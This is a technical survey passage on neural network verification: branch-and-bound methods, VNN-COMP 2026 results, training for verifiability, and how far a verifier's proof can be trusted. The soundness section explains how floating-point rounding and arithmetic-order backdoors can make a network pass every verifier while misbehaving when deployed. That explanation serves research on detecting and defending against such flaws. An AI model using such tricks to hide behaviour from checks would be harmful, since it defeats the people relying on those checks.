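The common framework makes it easy to swap components. Planet builds its relaxation once, for the whole search. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), the first version of this work, recomputes every bound for each subproblem, because a new split can narrow the ranges of other neurons. The narrower ranges improve the relaxation but take time to compute. Bunel and colleagues later found that updating only some layers is sometimes enough. Their combinations were in some cases almost a hundred times as fast as earlier verifiers. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification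 via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) starts from their framework and replaces the bounding and branching methods.

The order of subproblems matters mainly when the network is unstable, because in plain branch and bound a proof of stability has to settle every subproblem regardless of order. The 2017 version takes the subproblem with the smallest lower bound first, since a counterexample is most likely there and finding one ends the search.

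SMT solvers add conflict analysis to branch and bound. A clause learned in one branch can prune others, where plain branch and bound might have to repeat the same proof. Reluplex and Planet use conflict analysis, and Bunel and colleagues treat it as a source of pruning beyond what the relaxation provides.

### Splitting inputs or neurons

Halving an input's range produces two smaller boxes, so the fast bounding formulas apply unchanged, and the narrower range can tighten the bounds in every layer. Fixing a neuron's phase instead usually doesn't improve the bounds in earlier layers, and it can create a case that no input satisfies.

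These advantages depend on having few inputs. If a first-layer neuron has equal weights on all its inputs, halving one input's range narrows the neuron's range by 10 per cent when there are five inputs, but by only 0.06 per cent when there are 784. Halving every input's range once produces 32 boxes for five inputs, while for 784 inputs the number of boxes has 237 digits. Rules such as BaBSB, which tries every input before choosing one to split, also take longer as the number of inputs grows.

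In the example network at r = 1, the verifier can prove stability by halving the range of x1 and then halving the right-hand part again. The triangle relaxation limits class B's score to 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4 in the three resulting boxes, so this proof has three leaves, the same number as the proof that splits neurons. At r = 1.24, splitting neurons still takes three leaves, but repeatedly halving x1 takes eight, because the smallest lead is only 0.02 and the box at the right-hand edge must be very thin for the relaxation error to fall below that.

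Splitting inputs therefore usually works better for networks with few inputs and a comfortable margin, such as many controllers, while splitting neurons works better for image networks. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at once.

### α,β-CROWN

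α,β-CROWN uses backward linear bounds and splits only the problems that neither an initial attack nor these bounds can settle. The α in its name stands for the tuned slopes of the lower lines.

The β stands for multipliers that bring phase splits into the bounds. In the earlier leaf with both neurons active, the verifier needs a lower bound on 2·x1. It can use the expression

2·x1 - β1(x1 + x2) - β2(x1 - x2), with β1 ≥ 0 and β2 ≥ 0.

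Neither bracket is negative in this branch, so the expression never exceeds 2·x1, and its minimum over the box is a valid lower bound for any permitted multipliers. Setting both multipliers to 0 gives a bound of -2. Setting both to 1 cancels every term and gives 0, which is the true minimum. With the best multipliers, the check at a leaf is exact and needs no linear-programming solver, but the tuning may stop before it reaches them.

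α,β-CROWN also adds cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that exclude false solutions of the relaxation. They can involve several neurons at once, so they can go beyond the limit on single-neuron relaxations. One of its methods, BICCOS, derives such inequalities from branches that the search has already proved. If the search has ruled out both neurons being active, for example, the inequality d1 + d2 ≤ 1 records this, much as a learned clause would.

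These calculations are mostly matrix products, and the subproblems are independent, so a GPU can bound thousands of subproblems in one batch. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver.

### NeuralSAT

NeuralSAT keeps the DPLL(T) framework but uses a bounding method, supported by linear programs, as its theory solver. When this solver's relaxation rules out a counterexample, the SAT engine learns a clause.

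In the example network, this can produce shorter clauses than plain DPLL(T), whose four clauses all involved both neurons. Like Planet, NeuralSAT can learn that neuron 1 is active without first guessing the phase of neuron 2.

Duong and colleagues show the same process in a small network with four hidden neurons. Their verifier, an extension of NeuralSAT, first uses a linear program to establish that one neuron is always active, then splits on another. With that neuron inactive, the lower bound on the lead is 0.0001, which is just enough for a proof, so any counterexample must have the neuron active. In the active branch the bound is -0.0941, too low for a proof, so the search continues there with two undecided neurons instead of four.

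### Choosing which neuron to split

Splitting a poorly chosen neuron near the top of the tree can double the work below it, because the verifier then has to do almost the same proof in both branches. BaBSR estimates how much splitting each undecided neuron would improve the bound, in about one backward pass. Filtered smart branching (FSB), the usual rule in α,β-CROWN, uses these estimates to shortlist neurons, then computes the bounds that would result from splitting each one before choosing.

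*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, by Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), treats FSB as looking one split ahead and examines two splits instead. This takes longer, so they do it only near the top of the tree and then return to a faster rule. Their version for Marabou counts how many other neurons each trial split decides. If it decides p neurons in one branch and q in the other, the score is

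p·q/(p + q + 1).

A split that decides nine neurons in one branch and one in the other scores 0.8, while a split that decides five in each scores 2.3, so the rule favours splits that make both branches easier. Trial splits can also show that a neuron is active in the original subproblem, because this follows if it is active in both branches.

They tested lookahead on specifications based on activation patterns (NAP), networks used in computer systems (NN4Sys) and image classifiers:

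| Verifier and usual rule | Problems | Solved with usual rule | Solved with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, BaBSR | NAP (235) | 30 | 47 |
| Marabou, BaBSR | NN4Sys (120) | 80 | 80 |
| Marabou, BaBSR | digits (2,000) | 1,082 | 1,101 |
| Marabou, pseudo-impact | NAP (235) | 19 | 24 |
| Marabou, pseudo-impact | NN4Sys (120) | 82 | 94 |
| Marabou, pseudo-impact | digits (2,000) | 1,073 | 1,083 |
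| α,β-CROWN, FSB | images (1,072) | 617 | 619 |

Pseudo-impact, Marabou's own rule, estimates how much each neuron contributes to the total ReLU error during the search. The 57 per cent gain in the first row is much larger than the others. α,β-CROWN solved only two more problems, perhaps because FSB already looks one split ahead, but its proofs that needed splitting were faster on every network, by an average of 15 to 24 per cent. Lookahead can waste time on easy problems. It slowed one NAP query from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds, but cut a hard NN4Sys query from 538 to 66 seconds.

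*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, by Li, Song and Li (2026), uses the failed proof instead of trial splits to choose where to split. When the bound is inconclusive, the input that minimizes it shows where the relaxation is too loose. Finding this input requires no search, because a linear expression over a box reaches its minimum at a corner determined by the signs of the coefficients.

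In the example at r = 1, one such input is (1, -1), where the relaxation allows class B a score of 3 but the network gives it 2. Neuron 1's sum is 0 at this input, so its ReLU outputs 0, but the upper line of its triangle allows 1. Neuron 2's sum is 2, and its ReLU and upper line both give 2. The rule therefore splits on neuron 1, which causes the whole error even though both neurons have the same range.

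The rule multiplies each neuron's gap by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound. It leaves out errors from the lower lines because α,β-CROWN can reduce those by tuning the slopes. Replacing the coefficient with the real network's gradient worked badly, raising the average number of branches on one deep network from 8 to more than 300,000. An inactive neuron has a zero gradient, so a gradient-based rule gives it a score of zero even if its relaxation is causing the failure.

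This table gives the average number of branches, with average times in brackets, for three classifiers of small colour images (CIFAR-10) and one of digits:

| Network | BaBSR | Counterexample-guided | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10, base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
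| Digits | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

The reduction from 1,699 branches to 8 comes from a few hard problems, since half of the problems on that network needed at most one branch even with BaBSR. Li and colleagues treat BaBSR as the main comparison because, like the new rule, it doesn't use trial splits. But FSB, the rule α,β-CROWN normally uses, needed the fewest branches on all four networks and was the fastest on three, so the new rule is not a general improvement on it.

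Another approach searches harder for counterexamples and uses the result to guide the splits. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) solves a nonlinear program that describes every ReLU exactly, so each solution corresponds to a real input and gives a valid upper bound on the smallest lead. It then favours splits that match the phases in that solution. The search stops once the upper and lower bounds are within a chosen distance ε, which makes the method formally incomplete. If the smallest lead is close to zero, the search can stop without a verdict because the lower bound is still negative and the upper bound positive.

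### Clipping the domain

α,β-CROWN normally keeps the bounds on hidden neurons fixed during its search, because recomputing them all after every split takes too long. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) tightens these bounds using linear inequalities the verifier has already computed.

Their faster method, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box. In the example at r = 1, the triangle relaxation gives class B a score of at most x1 + 2. A counterexample needs a score of at least 2.5, so the verifier can discard the part of the box where x1 < 0.5. In the remaining part, both sums lie between -0.5 and 2. The narrower triangles limit the score to 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. This is below 2.5, so the verifier proves the network stable without a split.

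Phase splits also provide inequalities, but these don't always shrink the box. If neuron 1 is inactive, then x1 + x2 ≤ 0, which removes the half of the square on one side of a diagonal. The smallest box around the remaining triangle is still the whole square, so relaxed clipping has no effect here.

Complete clipping uses the inequality itself to tighten the bounds on each neuron. Suppose a later neuron's sum is 2·x1 + x2, which can reach 3 over the square. With x1 + x2 ≤ 0, the sum is at most

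2·x1 + x2 - β(x1 + x2) for any β ≥ 0.

At β = 1 this is x1, so the sum is at most 1. For a single inequality, the best β is either zero or a value that makes a coefficient zero, so the method can find the exact answer by sorting these values. With several inequalities, it adjusts one multiplier at a time.

In one comparison, a round of complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while the linear-programming solver Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds to produce bounds of similar accuracy. In Zhou and colleagues' example of relaxed clipping, which used a network with about 6,200 neurons in three hidden layers, updating the bounds over the smaller box took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for recomputing them from scratch.

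Clip-and-Verify reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96 per cent. Running time may fall by less, because clipping adds work to each subproblem. The developers of α,β-CROWN report that Clip-and-Verify can cut problem size and total running time by more than half when verifying neural Lyapunov functions.

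## Which networks have been verified completely

The annual competition best measures what verifiers can settle, because its organizers run every program themselves, on the same queries and on machines of equal cost. In July 2026, thirteen programs competed in the main track on 3,373 queries, divided into 24 sets. According to Ladner and colleagues, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent. Of the 209 it left open, 205 come from seven sets of queries about image networks in which every pixel may change at once, and only four come from the other 17 sets.

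### Rules and ranking

Anyone may propose a set of queries, and a set enters the main track if at least half of the participants vote for it. The proposer chooses the time limit for each query. Each team picks one of three rented Amazon machines, one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU and two with fewer processors and a GPU. Ten of the thirteen programs ran on the machine with 32 virtual processors and a 24-gigabyte GPU. Since 2025, teams have earned no extra points for speed.

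The best program on each set gets a score of 100 and the others get a proportional share. A set of 12 queries therefore counts as much as one of 1,080. These are selected results from the 2026 main track:

| Place | Verifier | Score, out of 2,400 | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
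| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

Vibecheck, a verifier new in 2026, combines most of the known techniques, including zonotopes, tuned linear bounds, mixed-integer programming and a branch-and-bound search on the GPU. Its developers built it over two months with an AI coding assistant.

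Marabou entered neither the 2025 nor the 2026 competition, so how it ranks against these programs is unknown. Its published results come mostly from its own developers, who used different time limits and machines. Of the programs in the table, NeuralSAT is the closest to a classical SMT solver.

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic program that runs an attack search, then tries linear bounds, and never splits a problem. It found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27 per cent as many proofs. Splitting and tighter bounds therefore matter mostly for proofs. The gap in proofs varies a lot between problem sets. SuperSimple proved 120 of the 121 provable claims about a group of malware classifiers, but only 28 of 96 in a set that includes networks made harder with ReluSplitter. It ran without a GPU, so it may have missed some proofs.

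The competition is not a neutral sample of verification problems. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 sets, and most teams tune their programs' settings for each set, though NeuralSAT's developers say they do not. Ladner and colleagues aim to reduce this tuning in future years.

### What the best verifier settled

The table gives α,β-CROWN's 2026 results on nine of the sets. Time limits marked "about" are averages, worked out from the total time allowed for the set.

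| Networks | Inputs | Parameters | Depth | Domain | Time limit | Proved, refuted, open | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 6 hidden layers | ranges of flight situations | 116 s | 139, 47, 0 | 100% |
| Collins bearing-life | 400 to 800 | 60,000 to 262,000 | not stated | 2 to 16 readings change by 5% to 40%, and other properties | about 350 s | 45, 17, 0 | 100% |
| Lattice networks | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | not stated | both inputs from -2 to 2 | about 600 s | 20, 12, 0 | 100% |
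| VGG-16 | 150,528 | 138 million | 16 layers | from one pixel to all of them | about 1,200 s | 18, 0, 0 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 19 layers | box, radius not stated | 100 s | 139, 38, 23 | 88.5% |
| CORA image classifiers | 784 or 3,072 | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 7 hidden layers | set around an image, size not stated | about 30 s | 25, 127, 28 | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 19 or 21 layers | box, radius not stated | 100 s | 127, 33, 40 | 80.0% |
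| Certified-training CNNs | 3,072 or more | not stated | 7 layers | box, radius 1/255 to 8/255 | about 360 s | 27, 11, 22 | 63.3% |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 2 or 3 layers | box, radius 1/255 | 100 s | 123, 0, 77 | 61.5% |

CIFAR-100 contains 32×32-pixel colour images in 100 classes, and TinyImageNet contains 64×64-pixel images in 200 classes. A ResNet, or residual network, adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, which makes deep networks easier to train.

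The aircraft networks that were very hard for Reluplex in 2017 are now routine to check. Three programs settled all 186 queries, and PyRAT proved each of the first 45 in under three seconds. The Collins networks are now just as easy. Seven verifiers, including nnenum, which used no GPU, settled all 62 queries about them. The reports don't separate the stability queries from the monotonicity and if-then ones, so it isn't clear which kind of claim failed in the 17 refutations.

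Verifiers have also been run on networks with one hidden layer that encode random 3-SAT formulas of up to 100 variables, much like the construction in the hardness proof. Four verifiers solved all 100 queries. PyRAT found a satisfying input for every satisfiable query but proved only 39 of the 50 unsatisfiable ones, so proving unsatisfiability was again harder than finding a satisfying input.

### Why parameter counts mislead

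The two largest networks in the table are among those with every query settled, and the smallest image networks have the lowest share of settled queries. Whether a query is settled depends more on the number of undecided neurons than on the number of parameters.

VGG-16, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, but about 103 million of them belong to a single layer of 4,096 neurons. Changing one input value leaves most of the first layer unaffected. Each neuron in that layer takes input from a three-by-three patch of pixels, so the change reaches nine positions in each of 64 filters, or 576 neurons out of 3.2 million. Later layers spread the change further, but many neurons still keep their phase. The 18 queries range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. The published totals don't show how many queries are of each kind, or how large the changes are. Saying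 that VGG-16 has been verified could therefore easily mislead.

The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Their designer combined several computations into one fully connected network, so many of the weights are zero. The domain is the whole square on which the network operates, but a verifier can quickly split it into small pieces. Another set contains image generators with up to 68 million parameters and five inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled 20 of its 21 queries.

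A tiny input domain also makes complete verification easier. In one set of queries, the domain covers a robot's camera moving by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, or turning by angles such as 0.00025 degrees. A real camera on a moving robot shifts by far more. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 queries in this set, on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters.

Even small networks can be hard to verify. One benchmark set concerns Lyapunov functions for a drone with a neural controller. The network has six inputs and 275 parameters, the fewest in the main track except for some of the logic puzzles. The domain is a ring-shaped region of states instead of a box around one input, and the time limit was under half a minute. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the 68 true claims, while PyRAT, which came third overall, proved none.

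Programs have refuted claims about networks with larger inputs than those in any completed proof. A set from Collins Aerospace uses a network with 1.2 million inputs, and four programs refuted all six of its claims. For binarized networks that recognize traffic signs, α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of 45 stability claims in 2026, but no program proved any that year or in the 2025 competition. This may be because these networks are unstable at almost every radius tested, which would leave few true claims to prove.

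### Shares of hard images

The percentages for the image networks exclude the images that were easiest to verify. For both residual sets, the α,β-CROWN team first removed every image whose stability it could prove with plain CROWN bounds. It kept some unstable images, around 18 per cent of the CIFAR-100 set, to catch unsound verifiers. The 80 per cent settled on CIFAR-100 is therefore a share of the images that could not be proved stable with plain CROWN bounds. The share of all test images would be higher, but the reports don't give the number removed.

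The effect of selecting queries can be measured on one benchmark set. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organizers, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It settled 95 per cent of the 60,000 queries. He then chose 60 for the competition, ten per network. Of each ten, two had taken less than 10 seconds, two between 10 and 100 seconds, and three between 100 and 1,000 seconds, and three had timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 63 per cent of these 60 queries in the competition, which also allowed less time per query.

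The 5 per cent of queries that timed out, 2,994 in all, used about 35 days of computing time without producing an answer.

Comparing years is also risky because the images change. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN settled 129 of 200 queries in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and 160 of 200 in 2026. NeuralSAT also rose, from 112 to 137, although the two years' reports list the same version of its code. If that listing is right, the 2026 images were probably easier, and α,β-CROWN improved less than its scores suggest. On the three other sets where it left more than 20 queries unsettled in both years, its results hardly changed, going from 175 to 177 on TinyImageNet, from 153 to 152 on the CORA image classifiers and from 125 to 123 on the vision transformers. The organizers hope to add sets designed for tracking progress from year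 to year.

### Training networks to be verifiable

The residual networks' results are partly due to their training, which used CROWN bounds to make them stable in a way that this family of verifiers can prove. A network of the same size with ordinary training would probably do much worse.

Interval training is the simplest version of the idea. It computes interval bounds over a box around each training image, then adjusts the weights to improve the worst case those bounds allow, which is the lowest score for the right class and the highest for the others. Ordinary training instead raises the right class's score on the image itself. Large weights widen the bounds, so interval training tends to shrink those weights where it can. With narrower bounds, each neuron's weighted sum is less likely to cross zero, so more neurons keep one phase throughout the box.

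In the example network at r = 1, class B's true maximum score is 2, below class A's score of 2.5, but the interval upper bound for B is 4. Interval training would therefore count this as a mistake. Multiplying the first layer's weights by 0.6 lowers the bound to 2.4, and the network is then provably stable without any splits.

The change also affects inputs outside the box. Along the line x2 = 0, the network used to switch to class B at x1 = 1.25, and it now switches at about 2.08. If the inputs in between belong to class B, the new network misclassifies them. Training for verifiability can reduce accuracy in this way, by making the network less sensitive to input changes that matter.

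Kaulen's six networks show how much accuracy is left. He trained them with a method called MTL-IBP, which combines the interval objective with training on images found by an attack. CNN-7 is a convolutional network with seven layers, and CIFAR-10 is the ten-class relative of CIFAR-100. All figures are percentages of the 10,000 test images:

| Images and radius | Network | Classified correctly | Proved correct and stable | Timed out |
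|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN-7 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN-7 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN-7 | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 |

Increasing the radius from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 lowers the standard CNN-7's accuracy on unperturbed inputs by 26 percentage points. The table doesn't show the full loss of accuracy because it has no row for ordinary training. Verification is easier at the larger radius, with timeouts falling from 6.58 to 1.34 per cent, probably because training for the larger box forces the bounds to be tighter.

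Timeouts can also hide which network is more robust. At radius 2/255, the wide network has the higher accuracy but the lower proved share. If every image that timed out were correctly classified and stable, the wide network's share would be 74.6 per cent and the standard one's 72.6 per cent. The wide network may therefore be more robust, but the verifier is too slow to determine whether it is. Kaulen makes a similar argument for the benchmark, saying that better training has limited practical value if nobody can establish the resulting guarantees in a reasonable time.

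The CORA set was designed to compare training methods. It has nine networks, one for each combination of three image collections and three methods: ordinary training, interval training and set-based training. Set-based training passes zonotopes through the network instead of boxes. α,β-CROWN proved 25 claims and refuted 127 within about 30 seconds per query, so at least 70 per cent of the claims were false. SuperSimple proved 21 without any splits, so most of the claims that any tool could prove were easy.

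The published results do not separate the three training methods or give the networks' accuracy, so they can't show how much each method helped or whether it reduced accuracy. The digit classifiers that Salman and colleagues studied are better evidence of how much training helps, since triangle bounds came closest to the exact answer on the network trained for tight bounds.

### Transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches, and each layer updates every patch using information from the others. The network computes the weight of one patch in another's update by multiplying numbers derived from the two patches and passing the results through softmax. Both factors in these products depend on the input.

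Products of this kind are not piecewise linear, and neither is softmax, so fixing the phase of every ReLU doesn't leave a linear program. α,β-CROWN can also split the ranges of other nonlinear operations, which lets it prove many claims, but it is not strictly complete for transformers.

The α,β-CROWN team proposed the vision transformers in the competition and deliberately made them small. The networks have two or three layers and divide each CIFAR-10 image into four or sixteen patches. The team also replaced layer normalization, which rescales values by a spread computed from the current input, with batch normalization, which is a fixed linear step once training ends. The networks classify about 60 and 62 per cent of test images correctly.

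The team selected images more strictly for the transformers than for the residual networks. It removed every image that plain bounds could prove and every image on which a strong attack (1,000 restarts of 100 steps each) succeeded. For a fair comparison between the two kinds of network, one can leave out the refuted queries. α,β-CROWN proved 76 per cent of the rest on the CIFAR-100 networks and 61.5 per cent on the transformers, although the transformers have at least 30 times fewer parameters.

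The program ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. No other program found a counterexample to any of them, but ACT gave ten wrong verdicts elsewhere in the main track. Until someone confirms its proofs, α,β-CROWN's count of 123 proofs is the safer figure. The top two programs would keep their places without ACT's result on this set.

### Language models

None of the query sets described in the 2025 and 2026 reports involves verifying a language model itself. The closest is safeNLP, which concerns small classifiers that take a language model's output as input. Verifiers have settled its queries completely.

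safeNLP uses two collections of sentences, one of ways to ask a chatbot whether it is human and one of medical questions. Each relevant sentence has variants with changed characters, changed words or new phrasing, with the rephrasing done by the chatbot Vicuna. Sentence-BERT, a language model, turns every variant into a list of numbers. The domain is the smallest box that contains the results, with 30 numbers per sentence. The query is whether the classifier labels every point in this box correctly.

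Each classifier has one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and about 4,000 parameters, so it is smaller than an ACAS Xu network. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 1,080 queries within the 20-second limit. They proved 418 claims and refuted the other 662, even though the designers had trained the classifiers against attacks inside the same boxes.

The formula does not include Sentence-BERT, which limits what these verdicts mean for actual sentences. A proof covers every sentence that lands inside the box, including all the variants used to build it, but a new paraphrase may land outside. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that Sentence-BERT might not produce from any sentence. The designers suggest using verified classifiers to screen messages before they reach a larger system.

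Research on the language models themselves is at an earlier stage. *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 preprint, works towards an abstract domain (a way of computing sound but incomplete bounds) for large GPT models. Ladner and colleagues list it among the papers by NeuralSAT's developers.

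## How far a verifier's answer can be trusted

A verifier's answer of "proved" is a claim that a formula has no solution. Three conditions, any of which can fail, must hold for that answer to show that the deployed system is stable. The program that runs must compute what the formula describes, the verifier must have no bugs that affect the answer, and the formula must express the property that the engineers need.

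### When rounding changes the answer

Most verifiers treat weights and neuron outputs as real numbers, but deployed networks usually compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have 24 significant binary digits. Neighboring floating-point numbers are 2^-23 (about 0.00000012) apart between 1 and 2, and twice as far apart between 2 and 4.

Take the example network with r = 1.25 - 2^-23, which is about 1.24999988. In real arithmetic class B scores at most 2r, or 2.49999976, so class A wins everywhere and the network is stable. A 32-bit program computes something else on the input x1 = r, x2 = 1:

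| Step | Real arithmetic | 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 2.24999988 | 2.25 |
| x1 - x2 | 0.24999988 | 0.24999988 |
| Score of class B | 2.49999976 | 2.5 |

In the first and last rows, the program's result falls exactly halfway between two storable numbers, and the standard rounding rule rounds it up in these cases. Class B then ties with class A, which counts as a failure. Adding the same four terms in a different order, (x1 + x1) + (x2 - x2), gives 2.49999976 without rounding, and class A wins.

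Failures like this occur in trained networks too. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained image classifiers to resist attacks and checked them with the mixed-integer verifier MIPVerify. They adjusted the brightness of an image until the verifier could only just prove stability, then searched the domain for an image on which rounding changed the network's classification. They found such images for several CPU and GPU implementations of the same network, but had to search separately for each because each rounds differently.

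Such borderline images exist for almost any classifier. The smallest lead within the box changes continuously as the box moves from a stable input to an unstable one, so at some point it is positive but smaller than the rounding error.

Failures of this kind happen only when the lead is tiny. If nobody is trying to fool the verifier, asking it to prove a lead of 0.001 instead of any lead above zero should prevent most of them. This does not protect against someone who designs the network to exploit rounding. Jia and Rinard also constructed networks on which CROWN, the method of backward linear bounds, gave wrong results. According to *No Soundness in the Real World*, Dániel Zombori and colleagues had exploited a different weakness, numerical errors inside the verifier's mixed-integer solver.

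*No Soundness in the Real World* itself hides backdoors that depend on how the deployed program does its arithmetic. The example network can illustrate the idea. Add a neuron d to it:

s = 16,777,216 + 1 - 16,777,216, d = ReLU(1 - s), score of class B = a1 + a2 + 3d.

The large number is 2^24. In real arithmetic, s is 1 and d is 0, so the new neuron changes nothing. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 2^24 gives 2^24, so a program that works from left to right gets s = 0 and d = 1. Class B then scores at least 3 on every input and always wins. In 64-bit arithmetic, or if the program subtracts before it adds 1, s is 1 and the backdoor disappears. Requiring the proof to show a larger lead doesn't help, because the proof concerns a network in which d is always 0.

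The paper's backdoors misled every verifier tested, including those whose bounds are sound for the real-valued network. An honest supplier wouldn't build a backdoor, but the order of additions can still matter in a network without one. On parallel hardware, this order may vary between runs, so the same input can produce slightly different outputs. The paper cites other work that created adversarial inputs just by changing this order.

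### Bugs in the verifier

A user can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but no number of runs can confirm a proof of stability, because the proof covers infinitely many inputs. Unless the verifier supplies further evidence, the user has to trust all of its code and the numerical libraries it calls.

Even checking a counterexample requires a rule about rounding. Until 2026 the annual competition accepted counterexamples that met the conditions within a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same query could both count as correct. Under the stricter rule that Ladner and colleagues describe, the input must now lie exactly inside the domain, and the organizers run the network with a fixed version of the same software. If the output misses the failure condition by no more than 0.0001, the verifier keeps its points, but its counterexample can't overturn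 another program's proof. In the example network at r = 1.24998, the input (1.24998, 0) is such a case, because class B scores 2.49996, which is 0.00004 below the required 2.5.

False proofs are normally discovered only when another program finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every query about a set of vision transformers. No other program could refute any of them, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) cites this episode as a reason for building test problems with known answers.

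Twenty-six small networks were trained to give a wrong answer on chosen inputs and the right answer nearby. The training kept the wrong class's lead small, since a large lead would have made the counterexample easier to find. It also attacked the network repeatedly and corrected the failures it found, storing the last 300 attacks on each input so that fixing one failure didn't bring back another. Every planted counterexample that a much stronger attack could find was then discarded. This left 206 false claims, and a verifier that reports "proved" for any of them is wrong. Another 260 ordinary claims were added so that developers couldn't assume every claim was false.

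| Verifier | False proofs on | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT | two networks with average pooling | an error in a shared library |
| Marabou, 2023 version | one tanh network and two vision transformers | unknown |
| Marabou, 2024 version | none found | |
| PyRAT | none found | |

Average pooling replaces each small patch of an image with its mean. The library behind α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT assumed that neighbouring patches touch without overlapping, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when patches overlapped or had gaps between them. On one network, both programs reported all nine false claims as proved when they split on neurons. Comparing their answers would not have revealed the error, because both programs shared it. The library's developers have fixed it. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how their program works with the solver Gurobi.

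Finding no false proofs is limited evidence that a verifier is sound, because the verifier may be unable to prove much, and the test can easily miss subtle bugs. α,β-CROWN produced no false proofs on the vision transformers, but it couldn't prove any of the ordinary claims about them. Zhou and colleagues also planted bugs in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see what the test would catch. One bug made the computed bounds too narrow, but it caused no false proof until the bounds had shrunk by 26 to 50 per cent, depending on the network and the verifier. Another discarded subproblems at random, and the test missed it until it was discarding about 40 per cent of them at each step.

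Five verifiers each proved 14 of the 60 SoundnessBench claims in the 2026 competition, so some of the claims are apparently true. The planted counterexamples are also no longer hard to find, since α,β-CROWN refuted 45 of the claims and Vibecheck refuted 39.

The competition awards 10 points for a right verdict and deducts 150 for a wrong one, so a program gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 93.75 per cent likely to be right. This discourages wild guesses but not confident ones. SobolBox, for example, samples the network's outputs, searches for their extremes and reports "proved" if it finds no violation of the property. Its developer calls these verdicts unsound, yet in 2026 SobolBox reported 204 proofs, received only two penalties and earned full marks on two sets of queries. A record without penalties therefore doesn't establish that a verifier is sound.

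A penalty does not always mean a false proof, because the published counts include missing and invalid counterexamples. Agate, a new program, received 955 penalties, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples. NeuralSAT received 86 penalties on the text classifiers. Its 963 correct verdicts there earned 9,630 points, the penalties deducted 12,900, and its score for the set was zero.

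### A correct proof of the wrong claim

A verifier can be free of bugs and still prove something useless, because the domain is wrong or the output condition is too weak. For example, if a specification accidentally requires both x1 ≥ 1 and x1 ≤ -1, no input satisfies it, and the verifier correctly reports "proved" for any network. A user can catch this by having the solver find an input in the domain before checking the output condition.

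Units are another source of error. Suppose a medical network expects a patient's temperature in °C with 38 subtracted. If an engineer enters a range of 36.5 to 40 without subtracting 38, the proof covers patients whose temperature is between 74.5 and 78 °C. The specification language Vehicle lets people state properties in the original units and includes the conversion in the formula.

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) applies Vehicle to a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood is too high. The concentration must stay below a safe limit however many doses the patient receives. A neural-network verifier can't check this requirement directly because it involves unlimited time and exponential decay.

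They therefore split the problem. A model of the body gives the greatest rise in concentration, m, that one unit of the drug can cause. If the present concentration is c and the network's dose is f(c), it is enough that

c + m·f(c) ≤ safe limit

for every c up to the limit. The concentration then stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies again. Marabou checks the inequality for the network, and the proof assistant Rocq checks that the inequality guarantees safety over any number of doses.

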